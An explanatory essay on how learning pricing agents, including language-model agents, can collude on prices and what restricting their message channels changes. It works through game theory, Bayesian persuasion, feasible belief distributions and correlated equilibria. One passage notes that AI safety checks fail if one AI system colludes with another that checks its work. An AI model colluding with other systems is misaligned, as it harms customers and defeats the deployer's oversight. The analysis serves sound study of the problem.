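# Collusion among learning AI agents through communication, and what restricting their messages does

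## Learning agents, message channels and collusion: the basic ideas

Collusion is coordination among some agents that raises their joint payoff while harming others whom the setting should serve. The textbook case is two sellers who keep their prices high together at their customers' expense. Firms now leave much of their pricing to software, some of which consists of learning agents, programs that change their behaviour with experience. Two such programs can end up colluding even though nobody told them to. If they can also send each other messages, they have more ways to collude, and the obvious remedy is to restrict the messages. How much that helps depends on what the agents were using the messages for and how much they would have colluded without them.

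### Two sellers and two prices

Take two pricing agents that sell the same product. In every period each one picks a high or a low price, and the profits are as follows (own profit first, rival's second):

| | Rival charges high | Rival charges low |
|---|---|---|
| Own price high | 10, 10 | 0, 15 |
| Own price low | 15, 0 | 5, 5 |

Suppose they meet only once. Undercutting a high-priced rival earns 15 instead of 10, and matching a low-priced rival earns 5 instead of 0. The low price is better by 5 either way, so both charge it and earn 5, though each would earn 10 if both charged the high price. Economists call the high price supracompetitive because it is above the price that independent competition would produce.

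Both-low is the only Nash equilibrium of this game. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of actions in which no agent gains by changing its own action while the others keep theirs. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, describes it in a way that suits learning programs, as a point where one more step of improvement by any single agent changes nothing.

Repetition changes the answer. Let the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight an agent gives to a payoff one period ahead compared with the same payoff now. Suppose both agents charge the high price until somebody undercuts, and charge the low price for ever afterwards (the literature calls this rule grim trigger). Staying high earns 10 in every period, which is worth 10/(1 − δ) in total. Undercutting earns 15 once and 5 in each later period. The high price therefore holds when

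$$\frac{10}{1-\delta} \;\ge\; 15 + \frac{5\delta}{1-\delta} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad 10 \ge 15 - 10\delta \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \delta \ge 0.5.$$

At δ = 0.4 staying high is worth 16.7 and undercutting 18.3, so the arrangement collapses. At δ = 0.6 the figures are 25 and 22.5, and it holds. At 0.95, a common setting in pricing simulations, they are 200 and 110, which is not close. Milder punishments usually need more patience. Garrido-Merchán works through a game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 in which permanent punishment also needs δ of at least 1/2, while tit-for-tat, which only copies the rival's last move, needs 2/3. (With the pricing numbers above the two thresholds happen to coincide.)

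The calculation assumes that each agent can see the other's price, since otherwise nothing would trigger the punishment. It also assumes that both agents already follow the rule. Always charging the low price is also an equilibrium, however patient the agents are, so the calculation shows that high prices can last but does not show whether two programs will arrive at them.

### Three kinds of learning agent

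A Q-learner keeps a table with a row for each state and a column for each action. Each cell holds an estimate of the long-run discounted payoff from taking that action in that state. After every period, the program moves the cell it has just used part of the way towards the profit it received plus δ times the highest value in the row for the next state. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, replicated the standard pricing simulation, in which the state is last period's two prices. With 15 possible prices, the table has 225 rows and 3,375 cells. The learning rate is 0.15, so each update moves a cell 15 per cent of the way, and the program tries random prices often at first and then ever more rarely. A table of this size can represent grim trigger, but whether training produces a working punishment is disputed, and Lopes de Moraes and De Losso doubt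 that it does. Q-learning also assumes that its surroundings respond in the same way throughout, and a rival that is itself learning violates that assumption.

No-regret learners work from hindsight. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, defines regret after n rounds as the gap between what the best single action would have earned and what the agent did earn, per round:

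$$R(n) \;=\; \max_{a}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\bigl(u_t(a) - u_t(a_t)\bigr)$$

Here $u_t(a)$ is the payoff of action a in round t, and $a_t$ is the action the agent took. A no-regret rule drives this gap to zero whatever the payoffs are. One such rule, exponential weights, picks each action with a probability that grows exponentially in the action's past total payoff. With k actions, a largest payoff of h and a well-chosen learning rate, its expected regret is at most 2h√(ln k / n). For the two sellers (k = 2, h = 15), that is about 0.25 after 10,000 rounds. The low price earns exactly 5 more than the high one whatever the rival does, so an agent's regret is 5 times the share of rounds in which it charged the high price. An expected regret of at most 0.25 therefore means that it charges the high price in at most 5 per cent of rounds on average. Such an agent competes because regret is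 calculated with the rival's past prices held fixed, ignoring that they might have been a reaction to the agent's own. In richer markets, the outcome can also depend on how the rival chooses its prices. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) proves that two sellers using common no-regret rules reach the competitive price, but that one such learner can end up at high prices, without any threats, when its rival optimises against it. A stricter rule, which leaves no regret about swapping any one action for another, leads play to a correlated equilibrium, where agents act as if following private recommendations drawn from a joint distribution.

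A language-model agent is a large language model, a program trained on a large amount of text to produce more text, running in a loop. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, describe the loop as plan, act, observe the outcome, repeat. In the pricing experiments, such an agent learns by reading its own history, which can be short. In the four-seller experiment of *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), each agent's only memory was a table of the last 20 periods and two notes it had written one period earlier, a plan and an "insight" of at most 40 words each. It was instructed to maximise long-run profit, and its instructions did not mention undercutting or coordination. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, stress that, unlike Q-learners, these agents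 have finished their expensive training before they enter the market. They also found such agents wary of price wars, and it remains unclear what in the training text makes them so.

### Who is harmed

Two robots may divide a warehouse between them to stay out of each other's way, and two sellers may divide a city's customers between them for much the same reason. The behaviour is nearly identical, and the messages that arrange it could be too, but the sellers' arrangement harms their customers, while the robots' harms nobody.

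*Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) cites a definition by Foxabbott and colleagues under which agents collude against a victim if they act to benefit jointly at the victim's expense. More traditional definitions also require a secret agreement and an intention. Both are hard to establish for a program, and Reid and colleagues use the word "colluding" only for a pattern of behaviour and its effects. That seems the right choice for learning agents, but Hartline points out that an observer cannot distinguish a seller who deliberately leads prices upward from one who posts a high price out of ignorance. Showing collusion therefore requires evidence of coordination as well as harm.

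Collusion can harm people other than customers. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes that many methods for keeping AI systems safe rely on those systems not cooperating, for instance when one system checks another's work. If those two systems collude, they harm the person who deployed them.

Collusion is tacit when the agents reach it only by watching each other's actions, and explicit when messages help. The distinction matters legally, even though customers pay the same high price either way. Dorner (2021), in *Algorithmic collusion*, explains that American courts applying the Sherman Act look for an agreement, usually through evidence that the firms communicated, and that parallel pricing alone is not enough.

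### What a message can do

In Dorner's account, colluding firms agree on a strategy, monitor whether everyone keeps to it, and punish those who do not. Firms can use messages for the first two steps, and also to share facts about the market.

A message can carry information about the state of the world. In Garrido-Merchán's minimal example, the world is in one of two equally likely states, and only the sender knows which. Both agents earn 1 if the receiver's action matches the state and 0 otherwise. Without a message, the receiver has to guess, and each agent earns 0.5 on average. With a single two-valued signal, each can earn 1. For the sellers, the two states might be strong and weak demand. The signal works this well because the two agents' interests are identical, while sellers' interests only partly align.

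Agents can also use messages to agree on actions, even when neither knows anything the other does not. When δ is above 0.5, always pricing low and pricing high with punishment for deviations are both self-sustaining, and a message such as "high from Monday" can settle which one the agents play. If they meet only once, the same message has no effect because the low price still earns 5 more.

Messages can also report past conduct. If sellers give secret discounts, a seller who loses sales cannot tell whether its rival cheated or demand fell. Exchanging sales figures might show which happened, provided the sellers report them honestly. These uses of messages overlap in practice. For example, "demand was weak last week" can be both a market report and a denial of cheating.

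Such messages are cheap talk, meaning that sending them does not directly affect anyone's payoff, they commit no one to anything, and the receiver cannot verify them. Patient agents that see each other's prices could in principle hold the high price without communicating, so some of the collusion that happens while a channel is open may not be due to the channel. The useful quantity is collusive capacity, the best joint outcome a colluding group can reach and sustain with the channels it has, compared with the best it could reach and sustain with none.

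### Public, private and mediated channels

Every agent reads the messages sent over a public channel. A private channel delivers a message only to its addressee, so with three or more agents a sender can tell each of the others something different. With two agents, the choice between public and private matters only for whether outsiders, such as customers or a regulator, can read the messages.

In a mediated channel, the agents need not message each other. A third party, the mediator, jointly draws a recommendation for each agent and sends each agent only its own. This correlates their actions even though neither has seen the other's recommendation. A random number that both agents can read is a simpler way to correlate their actions. The commercial counterpart of a mediator is a pricing service whose clients include several competing sellers. Dorner argued in 2021 that this "hub-and-spoke"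 arrangement was a stronger case for legislation than self-taught collusion.

What agents can observe without messages also varies. They may see one another's actions exactly, all see the same noisy signal of those actions (public monitoring), or each see a different noisy signal (private monitoring). Reports on past conduct can add the most information under private monitoring.

### Priors, posteriors and "shared priors"

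A message can change the probability an agent assigns to a fact. The probability before the message arrives is called the prior, and the probability afterwards is called the posterior. By Bayes' rule, the posterior equals the prior times the probability of receiving the message if the fact holds, divided by the overall probability of receiving the message.

Say a seller gives strong demand a prior of 0.3. Its rival always sends "strong" when demand is strong, but also sends it in three out of seven weak periods. On receiving "strong", the seller's posterior is

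$$\frac{0.3}{0.3 + 0.7 \times \tfrac{3}{7}} = \frac{0.3}{0.6} = 0.5.$$

(The numbers come from a courtroom example in Garrido-Merchán.) A seller that took the message at face value would have gone to 1. To make the correction, the seller has to know how often the rival exaggerates, which a learning agent has to find out from experience.

Writers on AI agents use "shared priors" to mean either a common prior or a shared model. Agents have a common prior if they all assign the same probabilities to the unknown facts before any message arrives. They have a shared model if they run on the same weights or were trained on the same data, which makes them reason alike. Agents can have one without the other. For example, two different programs may start from the same published demand forecast, and two copies of one language model may start from conflicting market reports.

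A common prior makes it possible to calculate which beliefs a set of messages can produce, while a shared model can align agents' actions without any messages. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes how an agent facing a near-copy of itself could reason that the other will probably choose as it does, so it should cooperate. For the two sellers, this leaves only the outcomes where both charge the same price, which pay 10 if both prices are high and 5 if both are low. Decision theorists disagree about this argument, but two copies with similar inputs may produce similar prices even if neither accepts it.

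### Five ways to restrict a channel

Someone who wants to limit collusion through messages can restrict the channel in several ways, alone or in combination:

- Closing it. The agents can still watch each other's prices, and they may still share a model.
- Capping its size, measured in bits per message or per period. One bit is enough to name one of two prices, and four bits cover all fifteen prices of the standard simulation.
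- Limiting its content, for example by allowing messages about demand and forbidding messages about prices. Somebody then has to decide what a message is about.
- Limiting its recipients, so that each seller's agent can write to its own warehouse or its customers but not to the other seller.
- Making it public. The agents may write what they like, but the customers, the deployer or a regulator can read it, and no agent can receive a recommendation that the others do not see.

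## Which combinations of beliefs private messages can produce

Suppose demand is either strong or weak, and two sellers start with the same probability that it is strong. A pricing service that has both sellers as clients knows more about demand and sends each of them a private message. Each seller updates by Bayes' rule, and the resulting pair of posteriors is called a belief profile. The service's rule for sending messages, called the information structure, determines how often each belief profile occurs. A distribution of belief profiles is feasible if some information structure can produce it from a common prior. Many distributions are not feasible, even though the service can choose any rule.

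### One receiver

With a single receiver, the only restriction is that the posteriors average to the prior. In the earlier example, a seller with a prior of 0.3 that demand was strong heard "strong" in 60 per cent of periods, which raised its belief to 0.5. In the other 40 per cent it heard "weak", which its rival sent only when demand was weak, so its belief fell to 0. The average is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3.

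A Bayesian agent's posteriors must average to the prior. Demand is strong in a share x of the periods in which the agent holds posterior x, so averaging x over all periods gives the overall frequency of strong demand, which is the prior. Conversely, a sender can produce any set of posteriors x, with probabilities m(x), that averages to the prior p. The sender transmits the message "x" with probability m(x)·x/p in strong periods and m(x)·(1 − x)/(1 − p) in weak periods, and a receiver of "x" then has posterior x. Economists call this result the splitting lemma, and Arieli, Babichenko and Sandomirskiy (2024), in *Feasible Conditional Belief Distributions*, trace it to work by Blackwell in 1951 and by Aumann and Maschler.

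Kamenica and Gentzkow built their 2011 model of Bayesian persuasion on the requirement that posteriors average to the prior. In the model, a sender commits to an information structure before it learns the state, and chooses the one that leads the receiver to act as the sender would like. Suppose the seller charges the high price whenever it believes the probability of strong demand is at least 0.5. Truthful messages would lead it to charge the high price in 30 per cent of periods, and the exaggerating rule raises that to 60 per cent. No rule does better, because if the posterior were 0.5 or more in over 60 per cent of periods, the average would exceed the prior of 0.3.

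### Certain of opposite things

Now suppose there are two receivers, both sellers, and the prior probability of strong demand is 1/2. Half the time, the service would like seller 1 to be certain that demand is strong and seller 2 to be certain that it is weak, and the reverse the other half. Each seller's posteriors average to 1/2, so they satisfy the splitting lemma for each seller separately. But a Bayesian agent has posterior 1 only when demand is strong and posterior 0 only when it is weak, so the two sellers cannot hold these beliefs in the same period.

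Milder disagreement can also be impossible. Suppose the two sellers' posterior probabilities that demand is strong are (2/3, 1/3) half of the time and (1/3, 2/3) the other half. Seller 1 then holds 2/3 in exactly the periods when seller 2 holds 1/3. Because each seller's posterior is correct on average, demand in those periods would have to be strong both two-thirds of the time and one-third of the time.

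This is a small case of the agreement theorem, which Robert Aumann proved in 1976. *Common $p$-Belief with Plausibility Measures* (Pacuit, 2025) states that two agents with the same prior who update on different private information must have identical posteriors for an event if those posteriors are common knowledge. Common knowledge means that each agent knows the other's posterior, knows that the other knows its own, and so on. In the example, each seller can work out the other's posterior from its own, so the posteriors would be common knowledge but unequal, which the theorem rules out.

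Real agents would rarely have common knowledge. Pacuit describes a result by Monderer and Samet, refined by Neeman, that relaxes this requirement. If both sellers are at least 90 per cent sure of the two posteriors, at least 90 per cent sure that both are that sure, and so on, the posteriors can differ by at most 0.1.

### How often two agents can disagree

Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues (2020), in *Feasible Joint Posterior Beliefs*, turned the agreement theorem into a bound on how often posteriors can differ. Pick any set A of possible posteriors for seller 1 and any set B for seller 2. Write E[x₁; A] for the average of seller 1's posterior, counting it as zero whenever it lies outside A, and likewise for seller 2. Then

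$$P(x_1\in A,\,x_2\notin B)\;\ge\;E[x_1;A]-E[x_2;B]\;\ge\;-P(x_1\notin A,\,x_2\in B).$$

The proof uses the fact that posteriors are correct on average. E[x₁; A] is therefore the probability that demand is strong and seller 1's posterior lies in A, and E[x₂; B] is the corresponding probability for seller 2 and B. Subtracting the second from the first cancels the strong periods in which both posteriors lie in their sets. The difference is then at most the probability that demand is strong and only seller 1's posterior lies in its set, which is at most the probability that only seller 1's posterior does so, whether demand is strong or weak. This gives the left-hand bound, and swapping the sellers gives the right-hand one. If each posterior lies in its set exactly when the other does, both outer terms are zero and the averages must match, which is Aumann's theorem again.

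For two agents, these inequalities are also sufficient, meaning that any distribution satisfying them for every A and every B is feasible. This restates, in the form above, a characterisation that Dawid, DeGroot and Mortera had already given in 1995.

The simplest case has a prior of 1/2 and two messages, "up" and "down". "Up" raises a seller's belief to r, which is above 1/2, and "down" lowers it to 1 − r. The two sellers receive the same message with probability c. "Both up" and "both down" are equally likely, as are the two mixed cases. With A = {r} and B = {1 − r}, the left-hand side is the probability that both sellers hold r, which is c/2. The middle term is r/2 − (1 − r)/2, or r − 1/2, so c must be at least 2r − 1.

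To see that this is enough, write out the messages state by state:

| | Both "up" | Only seller 1 "up" | Only seller 2 "up" | Both "down" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand strong | r − (1 − c)/2 | (1 − c)/2 | (1 − c)/2 | (1 + c)/2 − r |
| Demand weak | (1 + c)/2 − r | (1 − c)/2 | (1 − c)/2 | r − (1 − c)/2 |

Each row adds up to 1. Each seller hears "up" with probability r in strong periods and 1 − r in weak ones, so its posteriors are r and 1 − r, as required. The only entry that could be negative is (1 + c)/2 − r, which is nonnegative exactly when c ≥ 2r − 1.

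The stronger the sellers' opinions, the less often they can disagree. With posteriors of 0.6 and 0.4, they need to agree at least 20 per cent of the time. The minimum rises to 50 per cent with posteriors of 0.75 and 0.25, and to 80 per cent with 0.9 and 0.1.

Agreement has no corresponding limit. A sender can always choose c = 1 by giving both sellers the same message, either publicly or privately. Forcing the channel to be public removes the profiles in which the sellers' posteriors differ, but colluders who only need to believe the same thing, for instance that now is a good time to raise prices, can still be given the same beliefs as before.

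### Posteriors of 2/3 and 1/3

At r = 2/3 the smallest possible c is 1/3. At that value, in strong periods the service draws one of three pairs with equal probability: both "up", only seller 1 "up", or only seller 2 "up". In weak periods it draws "both down" or one of the same two mixed pairs, with probability 1/3 each.

A seller that hears "up" reasons as follows. "Up" arrives in two of the three strong cases and one of the three weak ones, so the posterior is

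$$\frac{\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac23}{\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac23+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac13}=\frac23.$$

The two likelihoods are swapped for "down", so the posterior is 1/3. Someone who saw both messages would know that demand is strong after two "up" messages, which occur only in strong periods, and that it is weak after two "down" messages. A mixed pair is equally likely in either state, so it leaves the odds even. The service sends two "up" messages with overall probability 1/6 and two "down" messages with 1/6, so c is 1/3, the least that r = 2/3 allows.

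Two independent market researchers who are each right two times in three would also leave each seller with a posterior of 2/3 or 1/3. The researchers would agree in 5/9 of periods, and two favourable reports would raise the probability of strong demand only to 4/5. The service's rule gives each seller the same individual belief but puts more of the information into the combination of the two messages. It needs only one bit per seller, so a cap on message size would have to be very tight to rule it out.

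The sellers disagree only until they share what they know. If they can communicate and do so honestly, they reach the same posterior, which is 1, 0 or 1/2.

### Three or more agents and the mediator's bets

For larger groups, *Feasible Joint Posterior Beliefs* gives a condition in terms of betting. The bets use tickets that pay 1 if demand turns out strong and nothing otherwise. A mediator who observes all the posteriors but not demand sells each agent i aᵢ tickets, where aᵢ is between −1 and 1 and a negative number means that the mediator buys. The price of a ticket is the agent's own posterior xᵢ, and aᵢ may depend on xᵢ. Every agent considers its trade fair and is willing to accept it.

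The mediator takes in the sum of aᵢxᵢ. If demand is strong it owes the sum of the aᵢ, and if demand is weak it owes nothing, so its worst-case liability is the larger of the two. A distribution of belief profiles is feasible exactly when no such trading rule lets the mediator take in more, on average, than its worst-case liability:

$$E\Bigl[\sum_i a_i(x_i)\,x_i\Bigr]\;\le\;E\Bigl[\max\Bigl\{0,\;\sum_i a_i(x_i)\Bigr\}\Bigr]\quad\text{for every trading rule.}$$

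If an information structure produces a distribution of beliefs, no trading rule can guarantee the mediator a surplus. The trades only move money between the mediator and the agents, and agents with correct posteriors break even on average, so the mediator does too. The converse, that every distribution with no profitable trading rule comes from some information structure, is harder to show. *No Trade and Feasible Joint Posterior Beliefs* (Morris, 2020) sketches a proof of both directions from the classic no-trade theorems, which show that new information alone gives people with the same prior no reason to trade.

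For the two sellers, suppose the mediator sells a ticket at price r to anyone who hears "up" and buys one at price 1 − r from anyone who hears "down". When the messages differ, the ticket it bought covers the one it sold, and it keeps 2r − 1. When both sellers hear "up", it collects 2r but may owe as much as 2. When both hear "down", it pays 2(1 − r) for tickets that are worthless in the worst case. Averaging over the cases gives a surplus of 2r − 1 − c, which is positive exactly when c is below 2r − 1, the same threshold as before. At r = 2/3 and c = 1/3, the surplus is zero.

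### Opposed beliefs and independent beliefs

A natural measure of opposition is the covariance of the two posteriors, the average product of their deviations from their means. It is negative when one seller tends to be optimistic while the other is pessimistic. *Feasible Joint Posterior Beliefs* proves that at a prior of 1/2 the covariance cannot fall below −1/32, and a few lines of algebra are enough to see why. Let u and v be the sellers' posteriors minus 1/2, and let w be +1/2 when demand is strong and −1/2 when it is weak. Among the periods in which seller 1 has a given u, the average of w is u, so E[uw] = E[u²]. The same goes for v. A square is never negative, and therefore

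$$0\;\le\;E\Bigl[\bigl(u+v-\tfrac{w}{2}\bigr)^2\Bigr]\;=\;2\,E[uv]+\tfrac{1}{16},$$

which rearranges to E[uv] ≥ −1/32. Some information structures reach the bound. One of them produces the profile (1/2, 3/4) in strong periods and (1/2, 1/4) in weak ones, each with probability 3/8. The remaining two profiles are (1, 1/4) in strong periods and (0, 3/4) in weak ones, each with probability 1/8. For comparison, the example with posteriors of 2/3 and 1/3 has a covariance of only −1/108.

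Correlation is the covariance divided by the spread of each posterior. *Bounds on the probability of radically different opinions* (Burdzy and Pitman, 2019) reports that, unlike the covariance, it can take any value above −1, whatever the prior. In the binary case the lowest possible correlation is 4r − 3, which approaches −1 as r approaches 1/2. At r = 0.51 it is −0.96, even though the sellers barely favor either outcome and their posteriors are never more than 0.02 apart.

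Burdzy and Pitman asked how often two posteriors can be very far apart when both the prior and the information structure can be chosen freely. Suppose the prior probability of strong demand is 9/11. The service tells neither seller anything in strong periods, and in weak periods it tells one of them, chosen by a coin toss, that demand is weak. That seller's posterior falls to 0. The other seller, having heard nothing, considers strong demand nine times as likely as weak demand, so its posterior is 0.9. The two posteriors are 0.9 apart in 2 out of 11 periods, about 18 per cent, and no choice of prior and information structure can put them that far apart more often.

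Between agreement and opposition lies independence, where a seller's own posterior gives it no clue about the other's. Two sellers can have independent posteriors spread evenly over the whole range from 0 to 1. Draw two independent random numbers, show one to each seller, and let demand be strong whenever they add up to more than 1. A seller that sees 0.7 knows that demand is strong if the other number exceeds 0.3, which happens with probability 0.7, so its posterior equals its number. (A service that cannot choose demand gets the same result by drawing the numbers to fit the demand it observes.)

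*Feasible Joint Posterior Beliefs* shows that three agents cannot have independent, evenly spread posteriors. The variance of the state w is 1/4, and each posterior accounts for 1/12, so the three together would account for all of it. In every period, w's deviation from its mean would then have to equal the sum of the three posteriors' deviations from 1/2. This is impossible because w takes only two values, while the sum takes a whole range of them. Every pair among the three agents passes the two-agent test, so checking a group pair by pair is not sufficient.

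*A Population's Feasible Posterior Beliefs* (Arieli and Babichenko, 2022) gives the exact limit on how far agents' posteriors can move from a prior of 1/2 when they are independent and each is either a or 1 − a. With two or three agents, the posteriors can be as extreme as 1/4 and 3/4. With four agents the limits are 5/16 and 11/16, and with a hundred they are about 0.46 and 0.54.

All of this concerns posteriors about the same event. Sellers may instead care about mutually exclusive events, such as each winning the same contract. Lang (2023) found the opposite restriction for these events, that posteriors cannot be too positively correlated (*A Belief-Based Characterization of Reduced-Form Auctions*). If exactly one of the agents wins and their posteriors are common knowledge, the posteriors must add up to 1. The organiser of a bidding ring could not make all three bidders sure of winning.

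### More states and larger populations

Demand may have more than two levels. Morris's proof gives a no-trade condition for any finite number of states, but the condition is hard to check. *Feasible Conditional Belief Distributions* avoids this difficulty by considering the agents' beliefs in each state separately, such as in strong periods and in weak periods. For any finite number of states and agents, the only restrictions are then those that each agent would face alone. Within a state, the sender can correlate the agents' beliefs in any way. In the table for "up" and "down", for example, r fixes how often each seller hears "up" in each row, but the sender can choose how often the two sellers hear the same message. The limits on disagreement appear only when one averages over the rows, because confident sellers mostly hear "up" in the strong row and "down" in the weak one.

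This makes it possible to calculate what a sender gains from privacy. In one of the paper's examples, good and bad projects are equally likely, and a manager wants at least one of two workers to stay optimistic when the project is bad. The manager's best rule is to tell exactly one worker, picked at random, whenever the project is bad. The other worker then gives it a 2/3 chance of being good. With public messages, the manager could do no better than say nothing, which leaves both workers at 1/2, because a Bayesian's belief in a false claim cannot on average rise above the prior.

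Arieli and Babichenko study how many agents in a population hold each posterior, regardless of which agents they are. Suppose the prior probability of a strong period is 1/2 and the possible posteriors are 1/4 and 3/4. The share of agents holding the higher posterior must then average 3/4 in strong periods and 1/4 in weak ones, but the sender may otherwise vary the number freely. With nine agents, the number of these optimists can be uniformly distributed from 0 to 9 but not from 1 to 8. Half of all periods are weak, so even if the sender assigned them the lower half of the 1-to-8 range, they would average 2.5 optimists out of nine, or 28 per cent, which is more than the required 25 per cent.

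They also ask how polarised a population can become, measured by the expected variance of its posteriors. With an even number of agents, the most polarising policy reveals the state to half of them and nothing to the rest. With three agents and a prior of 1/2, revealing the state to some and nothing to the others gives a variance of 1/18, about 0.0556. Revealing the state to one agent and sending the other two the "up" and "down" messages from the 2/3 example gives a higher variance of 0.0576.

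Their last application is persuasion. Return to the prior of 0.3 and let there be seven sellers, each of which charges the high price whenever its posterior is at least 0.5. In strong periods the sender tells all of them "strong". In weak periods it can say the same to 3/7 of them on average. If it does this by public announcement, all seven charge the high price in 60 per cent of periods and none in the others. If it writes privately to three randomly chosen sellers in each weak period, at least three charge the high price in every period. So a scheme that needs every seller gains nothing from privacy here, and one that can make do with three out of seven gains a great deal. (The calculation leaves out that a seller with a high price would rather not face four rivals with low ones.)

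### What the theorems assume

The first assumption is a common prior. Two sellers who start with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for the same event can openly disagree without being irrational, as long as they receive no information. Morris (1994), in *Trade with Heterogeneous Prior Beliefs and Asymmetric Information*, studied how the no-trade theorems change when priors differ. It can also be hard to tell whether a group has a common prior. *Topological Obstructions to Shared Priors* (2025) gives examples in which the agents' probabilities are compatible pair by pair, but no single prior could have produced them all. This cannot happen if all the agents assign positive probability to at least one event in common.

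Agents without a common prior might reach one by exchanging messages. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) gives an upper bound on the number of message rounds this takes. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the bound grows with the square of the number of agents and with the number of possible states.

Bayesian updating probably matters more for learning agents. Disagreement is limited because a Bayesian receiver allows for the sender's habits. If two sellers take every message at face value, and one hears "strong" while the other hears "weak", they become certain of opposite things, which the agreement theorem excludes for Bayesian receivers. A sender can therefore move the beliefs of badly calibrated agents further than the theorems allow for well-calibrated ones.

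Someone also has to know the state and commit to the information structure. A service that is only 80 per cent sure of strong demand cannot make a Bayesian client 90 per cent sure of it. A pricing service whose software applies a fixed rule comes fairly close to commitment, but a rival seller that chooses its message after looking at the market does not, because it may have a reason to lie.

### Beliefs about the other's beliefs

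So far each seller has acted only on its own posterior about demand. *Feasible Conditional Belief Distributions* calls the sender's problem in this case first-order persuasion. It arises when the agents do not affect one another's payoffs, or when they do but ignore what the others know. A simple Q-learner might fit the second description, because its table holds no estimate of its rival's beliefs. *On Information Design in Games* (Mathevet, Perego and Taneva, 2020) shows that for agents that reason about each other, information works through both beliefs about the state and higher-order beliefs, meaning what each agent believes about the others' beliefs, and so on. Together these form a belief hierarchy.

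A small example shows how much the upper levels can matter. A seller that raises its price earns 3 if demand is strong and its rival also raises, and loses 2 otherwise. A seller that leaves its price alone earns 0. Sellers consider raising only after hearing "up", which always gives them a posterior of 2/3 that demand is strong.

- Under the service's rule with c = 1/3, a seller that hears "up" gives a probability of 1/3 to strong demand together with an "up" for its rival. Raising earns 3 × 1/3 − 2 × 2/3 = −1/3 on average, so it does not raise.
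- With two independent researchers the probability is 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, and raising earns 2/9.
- If both receive the same message, the rival is sure to have heard "up" as well. The probability is 2/3 and raising earns 4/3.

The sellers are equally confident about demand in all three cases. Only their beliefs about each other differ, and this difference determines whether prices go up.

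## Which combinations of actions private messages can produce

A pricing service can also skip beliefs and act as a mediator, privately recommending an action to each seller, who is free to ignore it. In 1974 Robert Aumann described the patterns of joint play that survive this freedom, which economists call correlated equilibria. A probability distribution p over combinations of actions is a correlated equilibrium if no agent, having seen its own recommendation, expects to gain by doing something else while the others follow theirs. Wang (2025), in *Achieving Irrational Correlated Equilibria without Mediator*, writes the condition as an inequality, which amounts to the following for every agent i, every recommended action r and every alternative d:

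$$\sum_{s} p(r,s)\,\bigl[\,u_i(r,s)-u_i(d,s)\,\bigr]\;\ge\;0.$$

Here s stands for the possible actions of all the other agents, and $u_i$ is agent i's payoff. Every Nash equilibrium satisfies the condition, with recommendations that are independent of one another.

Recommendations cannot help the two sellers with profits of 15, 10, 5 and 0 if they meet only once. A seller told to charge the high price earns 5 more by charging the low price, whatever the other seller does, so the only correlated equilibrium is for both to charge the low price. A mediator can help only in a game where an agent's best action depends on what the others do.

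### A game of chicken

In chicken, two drivers head towards each other. Each would like the other to swerve, and both do worst if neither does. A pricing version has two sellers that either hold their price or cut it, and a ruinous price war if both cut:

| | Rival holds | Rival cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Own price held | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Own price cut | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

The game has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, one seller cuts and the other holds. In the third, each seller holds with probability 2/3. Holding then has an expected payoff of 6 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/3 = 14/3, or about 4.67, and cutting has the same expected payoff, 7 × 2/3.

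Suppose the service draws one of three pairs of actions with equal probability: both sellers hold, only seller 1 cuts, or only seller 2 cuts. A seller told to cut knows that its rival is holding, so cutting earns 7 and holding would earn 6. A seller told to hold knows only that its rival is equally likely to hold or cut, so holding earns (6 + 2)/2 = 4 on average and cutting would earn (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5. Both sellers therefore obey, and each earns 5 on average.

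The service can raise each seller's average payoff slightly, to 5.25, by recommending "both hold" half of the time and each mixed pair a quarter of the time. A seller told to hold then thinks that its rival holds with probability 2/3, and it expects to earn 14/3 whether it obeys or not. The two sellers can't both average more than 5.25, because if the service recommended "both hold" more often, a seller told to hold would rather cut.

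The scheme depends on each seller not seeing the other's recommendation. A seller that knew its rival had been told to hold would cut and earn 7 instead of 6. If the service publishes its recommendations, the sellers must play a Nash equilibrium after each announcement, and the most they can both earn is 4.67 each. Keeping the recommendations private therefore earns each seller about 0.58 more per period. Customers face high prices from both sellers in half of all periods instead of 4/9 of them, and they lose the price war that would otherwise occur in one period out of nine.

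Learning agents can also come to correlate their play without a mediator, because they all react to a shared history. Garrido-Merchán points out that ordinary no-regret learners reach a coarse correlated equilibrium, but not necessarily a correlated equilibrium. The coarse condition is weaker because an agent has to decide whether to follow its recommendation before seeing it. With two actions the conditions are equivalent, since a plan of always cutting changes an agent's play only when its recommendation was to hold. With three or more actions, the set of coarse correlated equilibria can be larger.

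### When the state is uncertain

If payoffs also depend on demand, it matters whether the mediator knows demand. Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris studied a mediator that does. It draws recommendations with probabilities that depend on demand and sends each agent its own recommendation privately. The result is a Bayes correlated equilibrium if every agent finds it best to obey, given what it already knew and what its recommendation reveals.

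Take the payoffs from the end of the last section, where raising the price earns 3 if demand is strong and the rival also raises, and loses 2 otherwise, while leaving the price alone earns 0. Let the prior probability of strong demand be 0.3. Without further information, raising loses money even for a seller that is sure its rival will raise, because 3 × 0.3 − 2 × 0.7 = −0.5. The service can nevertheless tell both sellers to raise in every strong period and in 9 out of 14 weak ones. "Raise" then arrives in 75 per cent of periods, demand is strong in 40 per cent of those, and obeying earns 3 × 0.4 − 2 × 0.6 = 0, which is just enough. No rule makes both sellers raise more often. (The same messages also allow an equilibrium in which neither seller ever raises, since raising alone loses 2. A Bayes correlated equilibrium is an outcome that messages can produce, and they need not produce it.)

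In a communication equilibrium, which Forges and Myerson introduced in 1986, a mediator knows only what the agents report to it. No agent can gain by lying to the mediator, disobeying its recommendations, or doing both.

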